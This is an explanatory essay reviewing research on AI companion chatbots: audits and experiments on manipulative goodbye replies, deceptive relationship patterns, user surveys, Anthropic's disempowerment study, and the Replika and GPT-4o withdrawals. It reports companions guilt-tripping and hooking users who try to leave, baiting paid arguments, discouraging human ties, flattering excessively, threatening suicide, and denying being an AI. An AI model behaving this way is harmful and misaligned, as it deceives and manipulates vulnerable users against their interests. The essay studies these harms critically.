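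Flourish's result shows that a chatbot can let people leave without manipulating them. It gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, and at least one would probably have appeared if its true rate were above about 1.5%. De Freitas has a financial interest in the company that makes Flourish. That company is a public benefit corporation, but we can't tell whether its legal form explains the result, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in offering a single companion designed for well-being and in having sold no premium extras at the time. The other apps' rates don't closely match how they earn money either. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate.

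### Why people stay after saying goodbye

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment with different people.

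| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The most effective was the teasing hook, in which Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after this hook, and it is so large mainly because people sent almost no messages after an ordinary farewell. The hook added 82 seconds on average, and people's extra messages averaged fewer than five words. In the goodnight case, Ana stays for another half hour, far longer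 than this experiment found or could have found.

In the ordinary farewell, the chatbot told people to take care and have a peaceful day, which gave them nothing to answer. Each of the other replies invited a response, and "one more thing" practically requires the user to ask what it is. A harmless question, such as "Same time tomorrow?", might also have kept people chatting for a minute. No group received such a question, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from having something to reply to.

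The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and checked which feelings went with staying longer or writing more. After the hook, curiosity went with staying longer. After the other tactics, the feeling was mostly anger, which went with writing more but not with staying longer, as if people were telling Jessie off. Enjoyment of the replies didn't explain any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the extra messages, because the researchers assigned the replies people saw but didn't control how they felt.

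Guilt didn't explain the effects either, which is surprising for messages like "I exist solely for you." But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Ana has confided in her companion for months, so she might feel guilty at a plea that a stranger would find creepy.

Some people seem to have stayed out of politeness, which the questionnaire didn't cover. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One reassured a pleading Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

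In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. People who received it were more curious than those who received an ordinary farewell (about 68 points out of 100, against 51), but they didn't enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than the others did. The hook therefore doesn't depend on attachment, though an experiment this short can't measure what attachment would add.

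### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a made-up company and read the app's reply to a goodbye. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued. Restraint and emotional neglect raised all four ratings. Premature exit raised only the liability rating, and only slightly. The hook did not significantly change any of them.

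So the tactic that kept people longest seemed to do the company no harm. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in the experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, so they may have noticed it and not minded. De Freitas's April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that people are less likely to be drawn in by curiosity when they think something is trying to manipulate them, so learning to recognise the hook might protect users.

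These ratings only measure what people say they would do with an imaginary app. A real user who has spent a year with a companion has much more to lose by leaving, and may tolerate pleas that she would condemn in an experiment. Another user might ignore one clingy message but leave after many.

Only about one in six of the manipulative replies in the audit used a hook. We would expect mostly hooks if operators had been testing goodbyes and keeping whatever worked best. Emotional neglect was more common, though it was the least effective tactic in the experiment and one of the most offensive. This is some evidence that operators hadn't yet optimised their apps' goodbyes by the time of the audit, and that many of the pleas came from fiction, from the people who wrote the characters or from training for something else. An operator that started testing goodbyes would probably end up with a companion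 that seems less needy and is harder to leave.

### Deceptive patterns in longer relationships

Goodbyes are easy to test because they come at a definite moment. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers tactics used at any point in a relationship. It defines these patterns as design features that exploit the human impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Its examples come from people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's conversations with Character.AI characters.

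Audits and conversation records show companions baiting users into arguments, discouraging other relationships, faking intimacy, repeatedly prompting users for another reply, asking to be looked after, praising users too much, and making them doubt their own judgement.

The arguments are the clearest example of a tactic that could earn money. Some users told the researchers that their companion had accused them of not really loving it or of being interested in someone else. One said that arguing quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay to continue. A user who wants to make up after an argument is unlikely to wait for the next day's free messages.

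A companion that asks for care affects users more subtly. One woman's companion kept interrupting cheerful conversations with lines such as "Don't abandon me." She could press a button to replace the line with a new one. Although she knew the button was there to change text, she felt bad using it, as though she had ignored someone.

Excessive praise can change a user's self-image. One participant told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. He replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see backing down as a smart way to avoid getting hurt. Whether this harmed her depends on what she was giving up. If Ana's companion told her that not calling her sister was a sign of strength, it would be using the same kind of reassurance to keep her from changing.

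The examples of isolation range from alarming to innocent. One companion offered to help a user get their parents out of town, and another suggested running away because parents "always get in the way". A third helped a user cut off contact with someone and called ghosting a necessary boundary, which could be good or bad advice depending on who the other person was. Hiniker and colleagues also include companions that say they are there to listen, which seems harmful only if they also suggest that nobody else will.

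These studies collected examples but didn't measure how often they occur, and participants in the romance study chose which parts of their chats to share. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) also lists designs without measuring how common they are. According to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's site, it narrows hundreds of manipulative designs from earlier research on other technologies to 37 that could apply to chatbots. Auditors can use lists like these to decide what to look for, but the lists don't show how likely Ana's own companion is to do any of what they describe.

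### Scoring companionship

Benchmarks try to measure how often chatbots behave in particular ways by giving many models the same prompts and scoring the replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that occur when people bond with chatbots. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

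These were general-purpose models, all now old, and nobody had instructed them to act as companions. The result suggests that a chatbot built on such a model will tend to encourage attachment unless its operator adds something to prevent it.

Reinforcing companionship isn't always bad, however. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from performed warmth, using interactive conversations in Chinese and English. A model scores well if it challenges users at the right times and, when appropriate, explores a problem before offering solutions. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the best at keeping users immersed in the story. If that holds for the models behind commercial companions, the most immersive companions may be among the least helpful when something is wrong.

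### How chatbots respond to distress

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied real conversations, including 145 suitable transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Another 110 people had talked to GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, once a week for four weeks. An AI labelled each user message as one of five kinds, such as distress or a strong belief, and each reply as one of seven, such as advice, reassurance or a follow-up question.

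The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a chatbot's replies. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value, under those rewards, of giving reply *a* to message *s*, the chatbot gives that reply with a probability proportional to e^*Q*(*s*, *a*), so a reply whose value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. These rewards summarise what the chatbot did and don't reveal what its operator wanted. Overall, the estimates fit new conversations about as well as simple counts of replies do, so we can read them as frequencies.

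When users were distressed about something in themselves, GPT-4.1 offered practical advice 30 percentage points more often than Replika and 25 points more often than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked questions, which it did 22 points more often than Character.AI. Another audit, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), had simulated users talk to Replika and found a similar pattern. Curiosity was the main emotion in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in 21%, while annoyance and anger each appeared in fewer than 1%. This supports Leuenberger's worry that a companion won't tell users when they behave badly towards it.

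GPT-4.1 asked distressed users questions less often as the four weeks went on. When users were distressed about themselves, the rate fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that disagreed with users, set a limit or referred them elsewhere became more common by about 4 points a week, but only 8% of these replies were disagreements. Chu and colleagues interpret this pattern as the chatbot gradually withdrawing from people who need its continued engagement.

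They treat follow-up questions as good for users, because questions can help someone think through a problem instead of brooding on it. Hiniker and colleagues classify ending each reply with a question as a deceptive pattern, because it keeps the conversation going. A question like "What did your sister say when you last spoke?" might help Ana decide whether to ring, but it will also keep her typing. An auditor can't tell which purpose questions serve by counting them, and would need to check whether the conversation helps the user think through the problem.

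The numbers also make the comparison between apps look more certain than it is. Donors chose which conversations to give, most of the Replika messages come from a few very long transcripts, and the Character.AI transcripts cover 112 different characters. The researchers found signs that Replika gave more advice to strongly attached users, but only 12 of the conversations they compared came from weakly attached users.

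### How often chatbots point users to other people

The best measure of how often chatbots encourage contact with other people comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify ChatGPT's messages. In the text version, on average, 23% of the messages a participant received reminded them of the value of human connection, and 15% suggested a social activity. The voice versions did both less often.

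These rates are surprisingly high, because a third of the participants had been given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, where a reminder to see one's friends would be out of place. The classifier may have counted any favourable mention of other people. The personal topics may also have invited such remarks, since a chatbot helping someone reflect on what she is grateful for will probably mention her family.

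Even if the rates are right, the suggestions may have had little effect. The text version gave the most encouragement, but its users didn't see more of other people than voice users did.

For companion apps, the nearest figure is for Chu and colleagues' category of disagreement, limits and referrals. It isn't much use here, because the category would include both telling Ana she is wrong about her sister and telling her to see a doctor. The AI that labelled the replies also missed about two thirds of those that belonged in the category.

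The farewell audit's method would work better. A simulated user could tell each app, in 200 separate conversations, that she hasn't spoken to her sister since the spring. Researchers could then measure what percentage of replies encourage her to get in touch, discourage her or ask what she wants, each accurate to within about 7 points. In a second version, the user would add that her sister used to hit her. A companion that gave the same encouragement in both versions would be applying a rule regardless of her circumstances.

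### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the largest analysis of real conversations that bears on influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations in which the chatbot could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with its own, or leading them to act against their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, not whether it happened.

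The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This overall average would be a poor guide to a companion's risks, because most people don't use Claude for company and about 40% of the conversations concerned software. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which make up most of a companion's conversations, about 8% had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three.

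Claude rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often, it agreed too strongly with something the user already believed, most commonly about what another person was thinking. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave or block them after hearing only one side. If Ana's companion judged her sister this way, it could do more to keep them apart than repeated goodnight pleas. The researchers call this a potential for harm because such judgments could also be right.

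Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative and sent the answer word for word. A few came back to say that they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, but they could count only people who returned to the same conversation and said so.

They also studied 4,150 conversations in which users seemed strongly attached to Claude. Users most often treated it as a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner, with anniversaries and files recording a shared history. Nearly all were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had made up. The potential for disempowerment was higher among more attached users. Attachment may not be the cause, since someone in a crisis is more likely both to cling to a chatbot and to ask it what to do.

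In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval stayed high where users had come to believe something false, and fell well below average only where they had acted on Claude's words or judgements and showed signs of regret. An operator could use such ratings to find harm that users noticed, but training a companion on them would reinforce harm that users missed.

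The researchers then tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people would prefer. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get it to take over a user's judgement, then used the preference model to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. So this part of the training didn't create the problem and wouldn't have corrected it.

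### What a company's own data can establish

A company can study conversations that outsiders can't collect. Anthropic's sample was large enough to find patterns that occur once in several thousand conversations, which an audit of 200 goodbyes would almost certainly miss. Its users were also people with real problems, whereas the farewell audit used GPT-4o to simulate users making small talk.

But outsiders cannot check much of the result. Two of the four people who wrote *Who's in Charge?* worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its judgements came within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe, because the model could rate a conversation as mild when a person rated it as moderate, and the conversation would then drop out of the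 totals. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the model so that other companies can repeat the study, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same conversations.

A company also chooses what to study and what to publish. That is less of a concern when the findings embarrass the company, and Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that users like being misled. In the conversations that Claude users rated, the potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users had started giving ratings.

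Because the study looked at each conversation separately, it couldn't follow users over time. It can show that Claude told someone to stop speaking to her sister, but not whether she did or how she later felt about it. Its findings also can't be transferred to companion chatbots, which have different users and instructions.

A companion's operator could fill most of these gaps, because it has months of conversations with the same users. PolyBuzz could probably also find out whether its instructions, its training or its characters' authors led to the 59% of replies to goodbyes that pressed people to stay. Outsiders couldn't determine this just by collecting more of those replies.

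## What users report in surveys and interviews

Researchers have to ask users what they did after a conversation, such as whether they called a sister, and whether they were glad they did, because transcripts only cover the conversation itself. In surveys, researchers ask many people the same short questions, while interviews and forum posts give longer accounts from people who chose to talk. All of these depend on what users notice about themselves, and the experiments on self-image suggest that users can miss a good deal.

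### Whether lonely people seek companions or companions make people lonely

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion", and of the 237 who donated their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that an AI classified as companionship.

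People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, with the likelihood falling by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in network size. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (coefficient –0.48, 95% confidence interval –0.70 to –0.25), and the gap was wider among people who chatted more intensively or confided more. But heavy use in general was associated with higher well-being, so an operator that tracked only hours of use couldn't tell which heavy users were unhappy.

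Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that having few friends mattered less to the well-being of people who used the app for companionship, as it should have if companions made up for missing friends.

A single survey can't show why using chatbots for companionship is associated with low well-being, because several explanations predict the same result. Surveying the same people again later helps to separate those explanations.

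| Explanation | One survey | A second survey of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people turn to companions | Companionship users are less happy | People who were unhappy at first use companions more later |
| Companions make people lonelier | The same | People who used companions at first are less happy later than their first answers would predict |
| Both, in a loop | The same | Both of these patterns |
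| Something else, such as a divorce, causes both | The same | Use rises and well-being falls between the surveys, and neither predicts the other |

*Living with AI Companions* reports a second survey of this kind. Several of the same researchers questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. (The first round probably includes many of the same 1,131 people, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.)

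People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so a year later (0.43), and those who did were slightly less happy than their earlier answers would predict. Intensive use at the first survey didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for people's initial happiness and current chatbot use. The coefficient was only –0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

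This counts against the idea that companion users were simply unhappy all along. But it doesn't rule out a third cause, since someone whose marriage ended between the surveys may have kept chatting because of it. The main models also don't estimate the effect of early unhappiness on later use, so they can't show how often lonely people turn to companions. Companion use and unhappiness could still each lead to the other.

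The paper's coefficients suggest that lower contact with people accounts for only about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract calls it the main explanation. People who chatted more intensively spent less time with others in person (–0.17), and people who spent more time with others were happier (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives roughly –0.02, which is the distance between the 50th and the 49th percentile. A link of –0.06 remained after the researchers took contact into account. It was no longer statistically significant, but it was still more than twice as large as the part that ran through contact.

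The researchers also asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatting reduced a user's time with friends or she chatted more because her friends had moved away. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants is better evidence on that question, though it didn't involve companions.

Nearly two thirds of the original participants missed the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the app less intensively. The researchers corrected for this, but acknowledge that the correction can't remove every bias.

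People who chatted more intensively at first used chatbots more for companionship a year later (0.32), even after accounting for their initial companionship use. This bears on consent, because someone who signs up to talk to a cartoon villain for fun may be confiding in it a year later, which she didn't agree to when she accepted the terms.

### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the role a companion plays affects its risks. The researchers used a language model to search 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums, rather than surveying users, and found 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion. The model assigned each companion one of ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit and disruption to the rest of the user's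 life.

Disruption appeared in 25% of interactions with chatbot coaches, 19% with guardians and 17% with friends. Romantic partners were more often linked to changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). The result for coaches is surprising because critics worry most about romance, and a coach sounds like the sensible choice. But people may seek a coach because their lives are already in disorder, and a post about a single moment can't show whether the disorder began before they used the chatbot.

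The model also used a loose definition of addiction. In one of the paper's examples, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming" at work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, but most people in a new romance would meet that standard. In a small check, the model's labels matched those of human judges about 80% of the time. The percentages are a rough guide to what people on these forums say about each kind of companion, and they don't show how many users are addicted.

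### Users who gained confidence

For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 adults recruited from AI companion forums on Reddit. One said that opening up to an AI had made them more confident and "more hungry" for social interaction in general. This person couldn't say whether the change came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it. Another described a "self-sufficient confidence" that came from doing something creative without having to justify it to anybody.

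A third user had used a chatbot every day for six months to analyse social encounters, then deleted the chat. "I realized I can do it on my own," they said. A fourth had built a game for practising conversation with characters with different attachment styles.

Younger users tell similar stories. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, using clues such as mentions of parents and exams. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to confess to a crush. Another tried different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than doing so with people, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit.

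These accounts support Leuenberger's suggestion that people can use a companion to try out being someone else. In most of them, the user decided what to practise, so they are good evidence for letting users choose their own goals, but little evidence of what happens when an operator chooses the goals.

### Users who couldn't easily leave

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romance with an AI. They recruited participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chats. The earlier example of arguments that used up a woman's free messages comes from these interviews.

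Several participants said that the chatbot had made the first move. One woman, who used the general-purpose assistants Claude and Gemini, said her chatbot wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another woman's companion took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Unlike a human friend who makes the first move, a chatbot has nothing to lose if it is turned down, and its operator may gain a subscriber.

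Some users found it hard to leave their companions. A Replika user decided to delete the app after her exams, but the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything." A Kindroid user wanted to quit but went back because his companions' faces moved when they talked. A third user tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI character, which replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat frightened her so much that she is scared to try another AI relationship. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description rather than from anything the operator planned, though the operator could still have blocked it.

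Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied describe role-play that changed how users saw themselves. After taking a break, one user noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved and how they saw their own personality. Another had become more like their characters than they were comfortable with. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-ratings moved towards the chatbot's personality, whereas these users moved towards characters they had played themselves. This could be good for someone like Ana if she played a brave character, but it may be more worrying for a teenager who spends every evening playing a helpless one.

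Other users were ashamed. Some expected people to think less of them for having a companion, and one felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they knew it wasn't real. In all, 1,730 of the 3,930 posts mentioned guilt, stigma, trouble at school or loss of control. But the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so we can't use this share to estimate how common such problems are among teenagers.

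Some of the shame comes from other people's contempt, and a user who expects contempt has a reason to keep her companion secret. If she does, her friends can't tell her when the chatbot seems to be changing her.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why users' accounts differ so much. The researchers interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with an AI, recruited mainly through RedNote, and concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. If so, the same companion could help one user and harm another. Loneliness can't be the full explanation either, since ten of the 30 also had a human partner. But it is hard to test through interviews whether the AI intensifies a user's existing state, because a user who is now miserable may remember having been worse off at the start than she was. Researchers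 would need to record her state before she started using the companion.

### Whether users notice an agenda

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and gave it aims that its users didn't know about. They recruited 22 adults through personal contacts, and most chatted with Day over several weeks. Day was sometimes instructed to keep digging into a subject, and sometimes to act bored and change it. Before each session, a second model wrote a psychological profile of the user and set goals for the conversation, such as exploring the roots of the user's guilt.

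Half of the participants said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. This doesn't mean they knew what the agenda was. When the researchers showed participants the profiles and goals, one said he'd had "no clue" that Day had goals for their conversations, and another decided Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation."

Participants also thought Day had reacted to them when it hadn't. One thought it had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but in that mode it didn't go deeper with anyone. A few laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour in the hope of influencing it. If Ana's companion stopped mentioning her sister, she might likewise think it had noticed her reluctance to discuss the subject, when the operator had only changed its instructions.

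Unusually, Day was instructed to present itself as human. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. Some participants disliked this sort of pretence, which may have made them more suspicious than users of an ordinary companion would be.

Suspecting a commercial motive doesn't always weaken a companion's influence. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought her companion's unprompted messages might partly be the platform nudging her to chat, but she still felt sorry for the companion. She said it might need company more than she did, since it could feel alive only while they talked.

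Little evidence shows whether users want a companion to urge them towards other people, and most of it consists of single remarks. Agarwal and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had shared good news with a companion. It thanked the user and added that they also had to meet real people, which left the user "in shock". The advice may have been sound, but it probably felt like a rejection because it came without warning from a companion that had been affectionate until then.

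The Replika user who struggled to delete the app got a gentler answer when she told her companion she would like to go out and talk to people. It agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." The reply could be kind or clingy, depending on what she needed. An auditor who counted only encouragement to see people would give it a top score and miss what the companion added.

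After learning about Day's goals, 12 of the 22 participants wanted to limit how the chatbot steered them, such as by telling it not to dig so deep on days when they were tired. That fits the case for opt-in goals and visible settings, but it doesn't show that users would object to encouragement they had asked for.

### How far a user's testimony can count

Suppose Ana says after a year that her companion has been good for her. We can't tell from her approval alone whether she's right, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from her later scores how she should have spent her ten evenings.

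A user's report that she is happy with her companion chatbot shouldn't be ignored just because the chatbot may have influenced her opinion of it. Spouses and teachers also influence how people judge them, and we don't usually dismiss someone who says she is happily married. If operators or regulators treated every satisfied user as a victim, they could justify almost any interference as being for the user's own good. Complaints would be open to the same doubt, since a user who is ashamed of having a companion may blame it for problems it didn't cause.

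How reliable Ana's account is depends on the question. She knows better than anyone how lonely she feels. Her memory of what the companion said may be wrong, but researchers can check it against her chats. When she explains why she has changed, she is often guessing, as Eom and Renner's more confident interviewee admitted. Some people in the Replika trial credited their companion with benefits that their other answers didn't show. When Ana judges whether a change was good, she may be using values that the companion helped to form.

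Users' testimony about a companion chatbot is more convincing when the chatbot's influence is unlikely to have produced it. A companion that tries to keep its users gives them no reason to think they can manage alone, so the person who deleted a chat after six months because they no longer needed it is better evidence of its benefits than someone who says she could never give hers up. Likewise, a complaint about pestering is more convincing from a user who still loves her companion. But many interviewees came from forums where people discuss AI relationships publicly and may be used to defending them, so they may have chosen the stories that sound healthiest. Pang and colleagues, who belong to the community they studied, report that several participants were relieved not to have to justify themselves. Sharing a community probably made the participants franker, but it may also have made the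 researchers less inclined to doubt them.

A more direct check is to show users how the companion has been steering them and then ask again. This is close to Baier's test of whether trust would survive if each side learned what the other was counting on. After Yun and colleagues revealed Day's goals, 16 of the 22 participants still credited Day with adapting to them and described those moments as meaningful, so at least some of what they valued didn't depend on being unaware of the goals. One participant said he would rather not know, because he would keep "looking for, like, hooks". That is understandable, but if he doesn't know how the companion is steering him, his approval of the conversations doesn't show that he approves of the steering.

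Researchers could also ask someone who knows the user but hasn't been talking to the companion. A user's sister, for example, may be wrong about why the user has changed, but she knows whether the user calls her more often than last spring.

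## Cases of withdrawn companions and of harm to users

When an operator changes a companion overnight, many users notice the same day and write about it while they are still upset. Researchers can then see how people react to losing a companion without relying on users' memories a year later.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the operator, Luka, 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. Companions that had flirted with their users now told them, "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024)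 reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions.

Luka hadn't warned anyone, and users didn't know why their companions had changed or whether the change would last. They wrote on Reddit about rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, the forums had about 23 negative posts and 24 positive ones a day. Afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. People were also posting much more, but the share of posts with such words still rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Software had classified the posts, so two of the researchers checked 100 that it had labelled as sad. Users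 explicitly expressed sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 they linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

The forums showed no similar change in mood in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused this one. It is much less clear how many users the removal hurt. The posts came from 3,784 people, less than 0.2% of the 2.5 million active users the paper reports for Replika, and upset users had the most reason to post.

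The researchers also surveyed Replika users about how much their companions meant to them. A group of 101, recruited on Reddit, felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not than to a close family member. Another 120 expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite car or app but less than a pet (64 points out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet). Kuyda's comparison of chatbots with dogs and cats is therefore close to how devoted users feel.

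On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February restore their old companion, including the erotic role-play. Replika's chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The Italian authority had complained about minors, which better age checks could have addressed. Removing role-play for paying adults did more to protect Luka from a fine than to protect those adults. If Luka had thought the role-play was bad for them, it would have had little reason to restore it for the users most attached to it. The cut-off date makes more sense, since new users had no relationship to lose. Nobody consulted users before the removal, and they influenced what happened next only by complaining in public and demanding refunds.

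De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether users would mourn less if they could restore the old version of their companion. They asked 320 people who used companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. They also told half of the participants that they could restore the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, as a score out of 100.

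| Imagined update | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The offer helped people whose companion had turned cold, but they still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion hadn't changed. When nothing had changed, the offer made people slightly sadder, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. In another experiment, even an update that made the companion better at understanding its user raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. So if people's guesses about their own grief are accurate, an operator can't avoid hurting users by making only improvements.

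### GPT-4o from August 2025 to its retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some ChatGPT users treated it as a friend or partner. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o.

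In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from that week and the next. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for practical things such as work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished they had been able to say goodbye. A Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares the old model to "a friend of my heart" and asks OpenAI to let people choose it again. But the posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they show how strongly some users felt but not how many did.

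Lai argues that people turned from grieving to protesting because OpenAI had given them no choice. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who complains that a company took away her choice is already close to talking about rights. The users' own words are more convincing. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

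OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. This explanation understates the reaction of users who said they were in mourning.

Users who selected the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. A woman who paid to keep GPT-4o as a confidant could therefore get replies from a different model when she began to discuss something personal.

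On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. If that is a share of all users, the total includes people on the free version, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported the previous spring would be half a million people. OpenAI said business and education customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than people who used it as a companion in ChatGPT.

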